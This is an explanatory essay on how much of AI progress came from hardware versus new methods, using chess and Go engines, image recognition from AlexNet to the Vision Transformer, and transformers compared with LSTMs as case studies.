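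Christiano also distinguished two kinds of software progress. Some improvements would have helped on the old machines, while others only adapt the program to more powerful ones. Running a new engine on old hardware measures the first kind, while finding how much computing power an old engine needs to match a new one measures both.

Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, ran a small version of the second test. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. The gap between them was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which tend to exaggerate differences. A good home processor became about eight times faster in those years, which alone would have closed 189 points of the gap. Hippke concluded that hardware explains 30–50% of the progress and software 50–70%. Counting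 in doublings gives a similar split, three for hardware and five for software. Hippke tested only very fast games, so the split might differ at tournament speed.

Part of the disagreement with Thompson and colleagues comes from diminishing returns. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Hippke reported that doubling computing power adds about 300 points on a very slow machine, but only about 30 after ten further doublings. A fixed program therefore gains less and less from faster hardware. The historical trend stayed roughly linear over sixty years, presumably because programmers kept rewriting their programs for the machines they had. The pacing claim describes the trend in chess well, but faster hardware would not have produced it without continual work on the software.

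### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero also searches a tree, but it uses a neural network instead of a hand-made scoring function. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

AlphaZero uses these numbers in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which runs hundreds or thousands of short simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that is new to the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move along the line. At each step the simulation has to decide which move to follow. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for KataGo, a Go program of the same type. It picks the move with the highest value of

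*V* + 1.1 × *P* × √*N*<sub>total</sub> / (1 + *N*)

*V* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the network's probability for it, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N*<sub>total</sub> is the number of tries for all moves from that position. After 100 tries, a move with a probability of 0.5 has a bonus of 5.5 if it is untested, but only 0.11 if the search has tried it 50 times. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rates most probable, then relies more and more on their results. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move it tried most often.

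Training begins with random parameters, so the first games are nonsense. AlphaZero plays both sides, records each search, and adjusts the network after the games to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**

plus a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large. Here *z* is the actual result, **p** is the network's list of move probabilities and **π** is the share of tries that the search gave each move. The first part is large when the network misjudged who would win, and the second when it gave a low probability to moves that the search preferred. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's first guesses. The network learns to imitate the search, the next search starts from better guesses, and the cycle repeats.

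Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, and call this arguably a more human-like approach. But AlphaZero did far more arithmetic on each position, so searching fewer positions does not mean it used less computation. It ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural-network arithmetic, each of which has about 65,000 multipliers according to Thompson and colleagues. Stockfish ran on 64 ordinary processor threads.

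### Removing human knowledge from Go programs

Deep Blue's approach did not carry over to Go. Chess has 400 possible positions after each player has made one move, and Go has more than 130,000. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, adds that nobody managed to write successful rules of thumb for judging a Go position. The first large improvement came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which did not yet use neural networks and brought programs to advanced amateur level on a small board.

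DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks, trained first on human games and then through self-play. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 in 2016. Thompson and colleagues estimate very roughly that AlphaGo used 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power. A factor of 100 came from twenty years of better chips, and a factor of 75 from using more of them. Moravec had expected researchers to wait for cheaper machines, but DeepMind could use more chips instead.

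AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, did not use the human games or the hand-made inputs. DeepMind also trained a version on human games for comparison. It concluded that learning from scratch took only a few more hours and led to a much stronger program (quoted in Marcus, 2018, *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*). This is the best evidence for the method claim in Go, because the comparison changed the source of the knowledge within a single project.

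A Go position has the same value after a rotation or reflection, so AlphaGo Zero made eight training examples out of each position. AlphaZero dropped this method, which would not work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction. It used the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), except that it scaled the random noise in its search to the typical number of legal moves.

| Program | Go knowledge besides the rules | Hardware during play | Result |
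|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Human games, hand-made inputs | About 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Board symmetries | 4 TPUs | Beat earlier versions by a large margin |
| AlphaZero (2017) | A network design first chosen for Go | 4 TPUs | Beat a three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |

The computation had moved from playing to training. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's games and another 64 to train the network, and Wu puts the Go run at about 41 TPU-years. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training, which amounted to more than two TPU-years. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points.

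AlphaZero's result in Go corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points, but its opponent was not the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind had trained that version in a separate run, for about a hundred times as long as the eight hours AlphaZero needed to surpass the AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol, and did not repeat the longer training. The match shows that a program can play at the same level without using the board's symmetries, but not which program would be stronger after equally long training.

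Go supports the pacing claim less well than chess does. In Thompson and colleagues' data from 1990 on, the computing power of Go programs nearly doubled every year, and each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 246 Elo points, almost the same as in chess. But computing power accounted for only 49% of the variation in Elo ratings, which typically differed from the fitted line by about 400 points. Spending on hardware peaked twice, in 2008, when MoGo's creators ran their new tree search on supercomputers, and in 2016 with AlphaGo. Both times, people paid for large machines after they had a method that could use them.

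According to a commenter under Christiano's post, KataGo plays at the level of a strong amateur when running on a single processor core and trying only one line per move. Older programs could not reach that level even on large clusters, so faster hardware during play cannot explain the improvement. The commenter still credits hardware, because it made training such large networks practical.

### Marcus's argument about innate structure

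DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Marcus thought this badly overstated. He wrote the abilities of any person or machine as

cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

where *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* minimal. In DeepMind's programs none of them was. The programmers had supplied the rules and the layout of the board, the tree search, and convolution, a network design that applies the same pattern detector at every point on the board. They had also decided by hand to use the symmetries for Go and leave them out for chess. Fan Hui was one of the paper's authors.

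Marcus compared AlphaGo with an earlier DeepMind program that learned Atari video games from the pixels and the score, with no rules and no tree search. He suspected that DeepMind had tried that program on Go and not reported the failure. This was a guess, but few people would expect the Atari program to play Go well. He concluded that AlphaGo's strength came partly from its additional structure, and that it illustrated "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

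He described the programs correctly. The disagreement is over whether tree search counts as the kind of knowledge that Sutton warns against in "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton considers search a general method, and AlphaZero's tree search contains no facts about Go. The same search worked for three games, whereas rules for judging Go positions would have been useless in chess. Convolution is a less clear case because it suits Go particularly well. But Silver and colleagues point out that it suits chess and shogi less well, and AlphaZero beat the best programs in those games too.

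The rules are knowledge about the task by any definition, and they matter more than their length suggests because they let the program work out exactly what follows from each move. Marcus was right that this limits what we can learn from AlphaZero about other problems. In Go and chess, both players see the whole board and nothing happens by chance. Marcus listed games such as Diplomacy and charades that require quite different abilities.

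Marcus also predicted that DeepMind was unlikely to have the same success if it removed more built-in knowledge. He was wrong about the rules. In 2019 DeepMind presented MuZero, which learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of looking them up in the rules, and matched AlphaZero at chess, Go and shogi. It could also play Atari games. MuZero kept the tree search, so Marcus's point about search still stands, but Sutton also favored search.

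### KataGo and the price of generality

Like AlphaZero, Wu's KataGo starts from random play and learns without human games. Wu trained it on about 27 graphics processors (GPUs) for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years, and it surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, which had taken about 74 GPU-years. Much of this fiftyfold reduction in computing came from general improvements. For example, KataGo makes most of its training moves after a quick search and only a quarter after a full one, so it finishes more games and gets more results to learn from.

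Other improvements were specific to Go. AlphaZero learns only who won, which is very little information for a game of perhaps two hundred moves. KataGo's network also predicts the final score and which player will own each point of the board at the end. If it misjudges one corner, the error appears in that corner, so the network needs fewer games to correct it. Wu also gave the network some Go-specific inputs and found that they still significantly improved learning. He wrote that AlphaZero succeeds without such inputs but "is also far from obsoleting them".

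So a program with more built-in knowledge beat one with less on a small budget, as Sutton would expect. The method claim also predicts that this advantage shrinks as training grows. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which describes a program trained to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, reports that KataGo was by then the strongest Go program available to the public and that its latest networks had used over 15,000 GPU-days of training, about thirty times as much as Wu's first run. KataGo still had its hand-engineered features.

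This does not refute the method claim. Thirtyfold growth is far short of the ten-thousandfold growth that a fair test allows, and to see whether the Go features still helped, someone would have to train a KataGo without them for equally long. The ownership predictions are also an unusual form of built-in knowledge. They direct the network's attention to certain aspects of a finished game, but it still has to learn how to play on its own. Wu thought that predicting the parts of a result as well as the whole could help with many other problems.

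### Stockfish and the strongest engines today

Stockfish is ahead in computer chess today, although AlphaZero's victory over it in 2017 seemed to settle the matter for chess. Volunteers later built Leela Chess Zero, an open engine on AlphaZero's model, which should now be in first place on a simple reading of the method claim. The Stockfish team reported with version 16 that Leela had been the challenger in most of the finals that Stockfish won, and with version 17 that Stockfish had taken its ninth consecutive first place in the main league of the Top Chess Engine Championship. Version 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18, and the team says Stockfish consistently takes the top spot in engine championships.

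But Stockfish has changed since AlphaZero beat it. Version 12, released in 2020, introduced a small neural network to score positions. Version 16.1 removed the old hand-written scoring function altogether, according to the announcement on Lichess. Much of the network's chess knowledge comes from Leela, an engine in AlphaZero's line that Stockfish now beats. The developers trained version 18, released on 31 January 2026, on over 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations. For version 19 they used hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had rescored.

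Stockfish pairs this learned judgement with a fast classical search. On the best hardware, version 18 can search over 500 million positions a second, more than twice Deep Blue's speed and about 6,000 times AlphaZero's. The search has long contained chess-specific shortcuts. One skips a line if the side to move would still be doing very well after passing its turn, because in chess almost any move is better than passing.

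The developers are also still adding chess knowledge to the network's inputs. Version 18 gained inputs that show which pieces are under threat. Version 19 dropped some of these as redundant and gained new ones for pairs of pawns.

In regaining the lead, Stockfish's developers discarded decades of hand-tuned scoring rules because a network had learned to judge positions better, which clearly supports the method claim. The search shortcuts and the new inputs are evidence against it, because they rely on chess knowledge. They remain useful because a chess engine has a fixed time for each move, and every calculation it saves lets it search further. Moravec's vision programs similarly had to be hand-crafted to run at all at 1 MIPS. Training compute has become plentiful, but computation is still scarce during a game, so chess knowledge still helps there.

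## Image recognition: AlexNet and built-in structure

AlphaZero's programmers could supply the rules of the game, but nobody can write down rules for what makes a photograph show a leopard. Before 2012, most computer vision researchers believed they had to design a vision system by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. They changed their approach within a year or two of AlexNet, a neural network that learned the task from labelled photographs.

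### The ImageNet contest of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of about 15 million web photographs in some 22,000 categories. Its creators hired people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to label the images. An annual contest began in 2010, with 1.2 million of these images in 1,000 categories as training data. Each program could make five guesses per test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. Later work mostly uses top-1 accuracy, which counts only the best guess.

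The winner of the 2010 ImageNet contest had a top-5 error of 28.2%. In 2012, AlexNet won with 15.3%, while the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features, reached 26.2%. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that AlexNet's figure came from averaging seven networks, two of which had also trained on the full ImageNet collection. A single network trained only on the contest's images had an error of 18.2%, so the extra networks and images account for about three of the eleven points between AlexNet and the runner-up.

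Training took five to six days on two graphics processors. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a textbook chapter, shows how to estimate the training compute. Running the network on one image takes about 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes twice as much again. Krizhevsky and his colleagues went through the 1.2 million images 90 times, so the total is

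2 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 3 × 1.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 90 ≈ 6.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP.

Each graphics processor was about eight times as fast as an ordinary processor of the time, which would have taken well over a month to do the same training.

Much of this history fits the hardware-first view. AlexNet's design descends from networks of the 1980s, which Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". In 2012 they expected to improve their results simply by waiting for faster processors and bigger datasets. But the pacing claim covers only the computation, not the data, and when they republished the paper in 2017 they called the labelled dataset the essential missing ingredient. New ideas also saved a lot of computation. AlexNet used units that pass on a positive total input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. A small test network with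 these units trained six times as fast as one with the traditional kind, a speedup almost as large as the gain from moving to a graphics processor.

AlexNet also fits the method claim, since a system that learned its own features beat systems with hand-designed ones. AlexNet's creators wrote in their 2017 prologue, two years before Sutton's essay, that learning beats programming for complicated tasks, given enough computation and data. But in 2012 they had written that their network needed "lots of prior knowledge to compensate for all the data we do not have", and they supplied that knowledge through convolution.

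### How convolution works

A convolutional layer applies the same small detector at every position in the image. For example, a detector with weights −1 and +1 subtracts the left pixel's brightness from the right pixel's at each position in a row, so it responds wherever the row changes from dark to bright.

| Row of pixels | Detector's outputs |
|---|---|
| 0 0 0 9 9 9 9 9 | 0 0 9 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 9 9 9 | 0 0 0 0 9 0 0 |

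In the second row, the edge is two pixels further right, and so is the response. An ordinary layer would connect each of the seven outputs to all eight pixels, which takes 56 weights instead of two. If such a layer were trained only on edges after the third pixel, nothing in its training would make it respond to one after the fifth.

The designers thus build in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Training sets the weights, so the designers don't specify which patterns the network detects. Later layers apply the same procedure to the outputs of earlier ones and can respond to combinations of edges, such as an eye or a wheel.

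AlexNet's first layer has 96 detectors, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, with about 35,000 weights in total. If every connection between the image and each of the layer's 290,400 units had a separate weight, the layer would have needed 44 billion.

The assumptions are not always true. Walton (2025), in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, gives the example of a QR code, in which one pixel is little help in predicting its neighbours. The assumptions are also incomplete, because convolution does not make a network treat a mirror image like the original. AlexNet learned to do so from mirrored copies of its training images.

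### Brooks's objections

Sutton acknowledged in his essay that modern vision networks still use convolution. Brooks thought this undermined the whole argument. He wrote that humans designed convolution, and that making a network learn for itself that objects can appear anywhere in the picture would increase the computation needed for training by "many orders of magnitude".

He also blamed some of the networks' mistakes on a lack of built-in traits. People have colour constancy, so they see an object as the same colour in different light. Brooks described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He argued that no person would make that mistake, because people know stop signs are red.

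Brooks argued that using more training images to fix such errors is just as much a way of building in knowledge, because people have to assemble the images and put what they want learned into the labels. People also have to design a suitable network for each problem. He called it "sleight of hand" to ignore this work. His last objection about learning was that datasets can have billions of examples, while a person may need only a handful to learn the same thing. The rest of his list dealt with energy use and slowing progress in chips.

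### Learning without convolution

A year and a half later, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google tested the first objection in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They took the transformer, a network design from language processing in which every part of the input can draw on every other part, and changed it as little as possible. Their Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and processes them like the words of a sentence. Each patch gets a set of numbers for its position, but at the start of training these numbers contain no information about which patches are neighbours. Some built-in structure remains, since people chose the square patches and some layers apply the same weights to every patch.

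The network learned much of the structure its designers had left out. Patches that were close together, or in the same row or column, ended up with similar position numbers. Giving the network two-dimensional positions by hand brought no improvement. Some parts of the early layers learned to draw mainly on nearby patches, much as a convolutional layer does.

The network needed a great many images to learn this. The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet for three sizes of Vision Transformer.

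| Images in first training stage | 86 million parameters | 307 million parameters | 632 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% | – |
| 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.1% |
| 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% | 88.0% |

Trained on 1.3 million images, Vision Transformers scored a few points below convolutional networks of similar size. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained on parts of JFT, Google's private image collection. A small Vision Transformer did much worse than a comparable convolutional network on 9 million images, but better on 90 million. Trained on all 303 million, the largest Vision Transformer reached 88.55% accuracy after further tuning. The best convolutional network trained on the same images with their labels reached 87.54% and used four times as much computing time. Differences in training could explain part of that gap. In a more controlled comparison,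 the transformers needed between a quarter and half as much compute for the same performance.

The same experiments included hybrids, which put a small convolutional network in front of a transformer. The convolution helped when compute budgets were small. One hybrid reached 84.9% with 1.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, while a pure transformer needed almost twice as much compute to reach 84.4%. With about 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, both kinds scored 87.1%. The advantage shrank as compute grew, as the method claim predicts.

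The lead over pure convolutional networks did not last. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented a modernised convolutional network that competed well with the leading vision transformers. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a convolutional design from 2021 the kind of training that only transformers had received. They trained it on about 4 billion labelled images for roughly 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips, and it reached 90.3%. Three vision transformers had scored 90.2%, 90.3% and 90.45% after training on a 3-billion-image version of the same collection. Smith and colleagues estimated that these would have taken 120,000, 130,000 and 280,000 core-hours on the same chips. Their convolutional network was optimised for those chips and ran less well on others, so the small differences in computing time mean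 little.

They wrote that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. That is a weaker conclusion than the method claim. In vision, the methods with less built-in knowledge caught up with the others but, in the fairest comparison, did not overtake them. The largest Vision Transformer of 2020 used about 6,600 times AlexNet's training compute, not far short of the ten-thousandfold growth that a fair test of the method claim allows. By then convolution was no longer an advantage, but it had not become the burden Sutton expects built-in knowledge to become.

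With enough images, a network that had to learn the layout of a picture needed no more compute than one with convolution, so Brooks was wrong about the compute required to leave convolution out. He would have been right that leaving it out requires more data. People with small datasets still benefit from convolution, and Walton describes compact transformers that use a convolutional front end for this reason.

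### Colour, labels and human work

Brooks's point about colour is harder to test, because he did not show that a built-in colour constancy stage would have prevented the stop sign error. AlexNet's creators had already tried another remedy. They randomly changed the strength and colour of the light in the training images so that the network would learn to ignore lighting. This lowered the top-1 error by more than one percentage point. A network can therefore learn some of this ability, but only because a person knew that lighting does not change what an object is and altered the images to reflect that. This supports Brooks's claim that the human work had moved.

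His broader worry about mistakes that people would not make was still justified in 2020. The largest Vision Transformer scored 88.55% on ImageNet but only 61.7% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that researchers use to test robustness.

Larger datasets did not always require more human labelling. Noisy Student, a convolutional network that Dosovitskiy and colleagues used for comparison, learned from ImageNet's labelled images and 300 million unlabelled ones. It reached 88.4–88.5% accuracy, nearly the same as the largest Vision Transformer, whose training set was entirely labelled. Noisy Student took about five times as much computing time, so its developers had in effect replaced labels with computation. The two networks also differed in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of labels. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried the first stage of training without labels, by having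 a smaller transformer predict hidden patches of images, it scored 4 points lower than the version trained with labels.

People have also had to keep correcting the labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, 2026) trained seven people to relabel the 50,000 ImageNet images that researchers usually use to compare their programs. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from more than one category. If so, a program that made no mistakes would agree with at most 88% of the original labels. The best networks score above 90%, so they must have learned to repeat some of the labellers' errors. Differences of a few tenths of a point between these networks are therefore a poor measure of how well they see.

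Programs now help people label images. In an earlier study by the same group, annotators reconsidered difficult images on which they had disagreed with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and in about half the cases they accepted its answer or added it to theirs. Volkov and colleagues got the best results by combining people and models. They also had to revise their instructions repeatedly, for instance to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun, which more computation can't settle until someone decides what the category is for.

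The claim that people must design a specific network for each problem has held up less well. The Vision Transformer came from language processing and needed very little image-specific design. Brooks still repeated a version of the claim in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), he argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models succeeded because engineers had carefully designed a front end for each kind of data. For image labelling, this was true of AlexNet, but the Vision Transformer's front end just cuts the picture into squares, which takes little careful engineering.

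Vision thus supports the narrow version of the method claim, which counts only what designers themselves build in. It does not support the wide version, because these networks learned nearly everything about leopards and stop signs from examples that people had labelled.

### Learning from a few examples

AlexNet was trained on about 1,200 photographs of each category, with each photograph used 90 times. A child needs far fewer to recognise a leopard. Brooks's comparison still holds for the total amount of training data, which grew from about a million images to billions in the decade after AlexNet.

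It holds less well for learning one more category. Dosovitskiy and colleagues took a Vision Transformer trained on their large collection, left its parameters unchanged, and fitted only a simple final step to five labelled images per ImageNet category. The network got 64% right on the first guess, slightly better than AlexNet after its full training. The earlier training set had 18,000 categories and probably included many of the same objects, so the network was not learning them from nothing. But a person who learns a new animal from one picture has also spent years looking at other things.

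Adults also need practice for the contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a retrospective on the contest's first years, reports a top-5 error of 5.1% for one trained annotator and 12.0% for another. Untrained people often failed to consider the right category because they did not know it was on the list. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning program's error fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the classification track ended. The programs had beaten people at sorting photographs into a fixed list of 1,000 categories, many of which few people could name. This is a narrower ability than the one Brooks had in mind.

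### How much compute better methods saved

The falling error rates do not show how much of the progress came from hardware. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, separated hardware improvements from other gains by holding performance fixed. They retrained well-known networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and counted the FLOP each one needed to match AlexNet's top-5 accuracy, which was 79.1% in their version. The most efficient network of 2019 needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. This compute efficiency gain, the factor by which better methods or data cut the training compute needed for the same performance, doubled every 16 months. They estimated that hardware improved by a factor of 11 over the same seven years.

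The 2019 network, EfficientNet, matched AlexNet's accuracy with 22 times fewer passes through the images and half as much arithmetic in each pass. Hernandez and Brown credit several general improvements, including adding shortcuts that carry signals past some layers and leaving out connections that contribute little. An automated search over network designs also helped, another case of computation doing work that Brooks assigned to people.

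The figure depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet came within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown believe that their method mostly underestimates the gain, because it leaves out the improvement from AlexNet itself. Earlier methods might have needed vastly more compute to match AlexNet's accuracy, if they could have matched it at all.

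In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) objected that the result depends heavily on the chosen accuracy target. An easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because old networks can reach it with a little more compute. With a hard target, the methods seem to account for all the progress, because old networks might never reach it. They calculated that the time for the required compute to halve ranged from about eight months for an easy target to less than one month for a hard one.

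They therefore fitted a formula to published results for more than a hundred networks. In simplified form, it says that

error ≈ *A* / *C*<sup>0.154</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>0.063</sup>

where *C* is training compute, *D* is the number of training images, and *A* and *B* fall over time as methods improve. Ten times the compute reduces the first part of the error by about 30%, and ten times the images reduce the second by about 14%. On this estimate, better methods halved the compute requirement every nine months, but the 95% confidence interval runs from four months to 25.

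Erdil and Besiroglu also compared particular pairs of networks, dividing the credit for the improvement from one to the other among its causes. The split depends on which change is counted first, since extra compute may help a new design more than an old one, so they averaged over all possible orders.

| Improvement | Better methods | More compute | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
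| AlexNet to the largest Vision Transformer of 2020 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 to the same Vision Transformer | 35% | 43% | 21% |

Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates suggest that methods mattered most in the years just after AlexNet, and that compute and data mattered most later. Over the whole period, the estimated contributions of methods and compute are equal, so the claim that hardware set the pace accounts for only about half of the progress. However, the data are too sparse to establish a trend, and Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that methods improved at a constant rate.

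In a small experiment, Andrej Karpathy took a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and added modern techniques without using more data or compute. Its error fell by more than half. This result fits McCarthy's emphasis on ideas better than Moravec's emphasis on hardware.

These measurements are several years old, and more recent work has concentrated on language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) still cites the 44-fold gain for vision. In its own experiments with language models, the gain from some new methods depended on how much compute the developer used, which is a reason not to apply the 44-fold figure to today's much larger vision models. Karpathy had seen a hint of this with images when he gave a miniature Vision Transformer the same compute as the 1989 network and it performed poorly.

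## The transformer: an invention whose value grows with compute

The transformer is the strongest single case for ideas over hardware. Eight researchers at Google published it in 2017, and within a few years it had displaced the recurrent networks that most language programs used. The most common of these was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997. If a transformer needs far less computation than an LSTM for the same result, a good idea saved researchers from having to wait for faster hardware or buy more of it.

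### How an LSTM and a transformer process text

A language program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. An LSTM goes through the tokens in order and keeps a memory, which is another list of numbers. In a common version, each number in the memory changes at every token according to

new memory = *f* × old memory + (1 − *f*) × candidate

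The network uses the current token and its output at the previous token to calculate the candidate and *f*, the share of the old memory to keep. If *f* stays at 0.99, 37% of a stored value survives a hundred tokens, but if it stays at 0.9, almost none does.

A recurrent network needs the output of each step before it can start the next, so it has to process a passage one token at a time, however many processors are available. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed this dependence by dropping recurrence and keeping attention, a mechanism that earlier networks had used alongside it.

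In an attention layer, the network calculates three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with every token's key by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Dividing the sum by the square root of the list's length gives a score *s*. Token *j* then receives the weight

*e*<sup>*s<sub>j</sub>*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*s*<sub>1</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*s*<sub>2</sub></sup> + … + *e*<sup>*s<sub>n</sub>*</sup>)

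and the network adds up the values of all tokens in these proportions. Take the sentence "The ferry left late because it needed fuel", and suppose that the query for "it" scores 2 against "ferry" and 0 against "left" and "late". Ignoring the other words, "ferry" gets 79% of the weight and the other two get about 11% each, so the new numbers for "it" mostly carry information about the ferry. Training sets the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values.

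Attention doesn't account for word order, so each token also gets position numbers, as the patches do in the Vision Transformer. When the network is learning to predict text, the designers hide the later tokens, which would reveal the answer.

The comparisons within a layer don't depend on one another, and during training the computer already has the whole passage, so it can update all the tokens at once. An LSTM layer needs a thousand consecutive steps to process a thousand tokens, while an attention layer needs the same small number of consecutive steps for a passage of any length. A trained transformer still has to generate text one token at a time.

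This suits graphics processors, which have thousands of small arithmetic units working at once and are fastest at multiplying large tables of numbers. With all the queries in one table and all the keys in another, the processor can make all the comparisons in one such multiplication. An LSTM can keep the processor busier by handling many passages at once, but memory limits how many.

However, attention needs more arithmetic than recurrence for long passages. Vaswani and colleagues calculate that, for a passage of *n* tokens with *d* numbers each, an attention layer needs on the order of *n*²*d* operations and a recurrent layer *nd*². With 512 numbers per token, attention needs about a fifth as many operations as recurrence for 100 tokens and ten times as many for 5,120.

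### Training time in 2017

Vaswani and colleagues trained their translation models on one machine with eight graphics processors. The base model took 12 hours and the big one took three and a half days. The table gives their English-to-German results in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

| System | BLEU | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's earlier recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
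| ConvS2S, a convolutional system | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Several ConvS2S networks combined | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

The big transformer scored almost four points more than the recurrent system for the same estimated compute. Vaswani and colleagues estimated compute by multiplying training time by the number of processors and their typical speed, which counts idle time as compute. The figures therefore combine two advantages, needing fewer operations and making better use of the chips.

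Like the transformer, ConvS2S could process all the tokens of a sentence in parallel. The base transformer still beat it with about a third of the compute, so suitability for parallel hardware can't fully explain the transformer's advantage.

### The contribution of single improvements

Gundlach and colleagues studied where language models' gains in compute efficiency had come from, counting operations instead of processor time. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

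They began with ablations, experiments that remove one improvement at a time. They put older components back into a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, retrained it, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a log-perplexity (average error in predicting the next token) of 5.3.

Most single changes gave less than a twofold gain. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. AdamW, a newer method of adjusting the parameters during training, gave a 1.67-fold gain over the simple method it replaced, and a newer way of encoding positions gave a 1.44-fold gain. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps made less than a 5% difference.

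The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the step from LSTM to transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold advantage for the modern transformer over an LSTM, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T. The test would therefore exaggerate how much engines have improved.

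At this scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold gain, even with generous estimates for improvements they had not tested.

### Two error curves with different slopes

They found a possible explanation by training the same designs at several sizes. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. To the best results at each level of compute *C*, they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error, of the form

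log-perplexity = 1.9 + *A* / *C*<sup>α</sup>

The 1.9 is their estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is, so no model can get below it. *A* is 86.2 and α is 0.093 for the modern transformer, compared with 39.7 and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the transformer's avoidable error by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%.

This seemingly small difference compounds. Solving the formula for compute shows that a model needs (*A* / *target*)<sup>1/α</sup> FLOP to reduce its avoidable error to a given target.

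| Target for avoidable error | Transformer needs (FLOP) | LSTM needs (FLOP) | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 2.0 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.4-fold |
| 3.4 | 1.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 8.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 7-fold |
| 2.5 | 3.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 8.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 25-fold |
| 1.5 | 8.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 210-fold |
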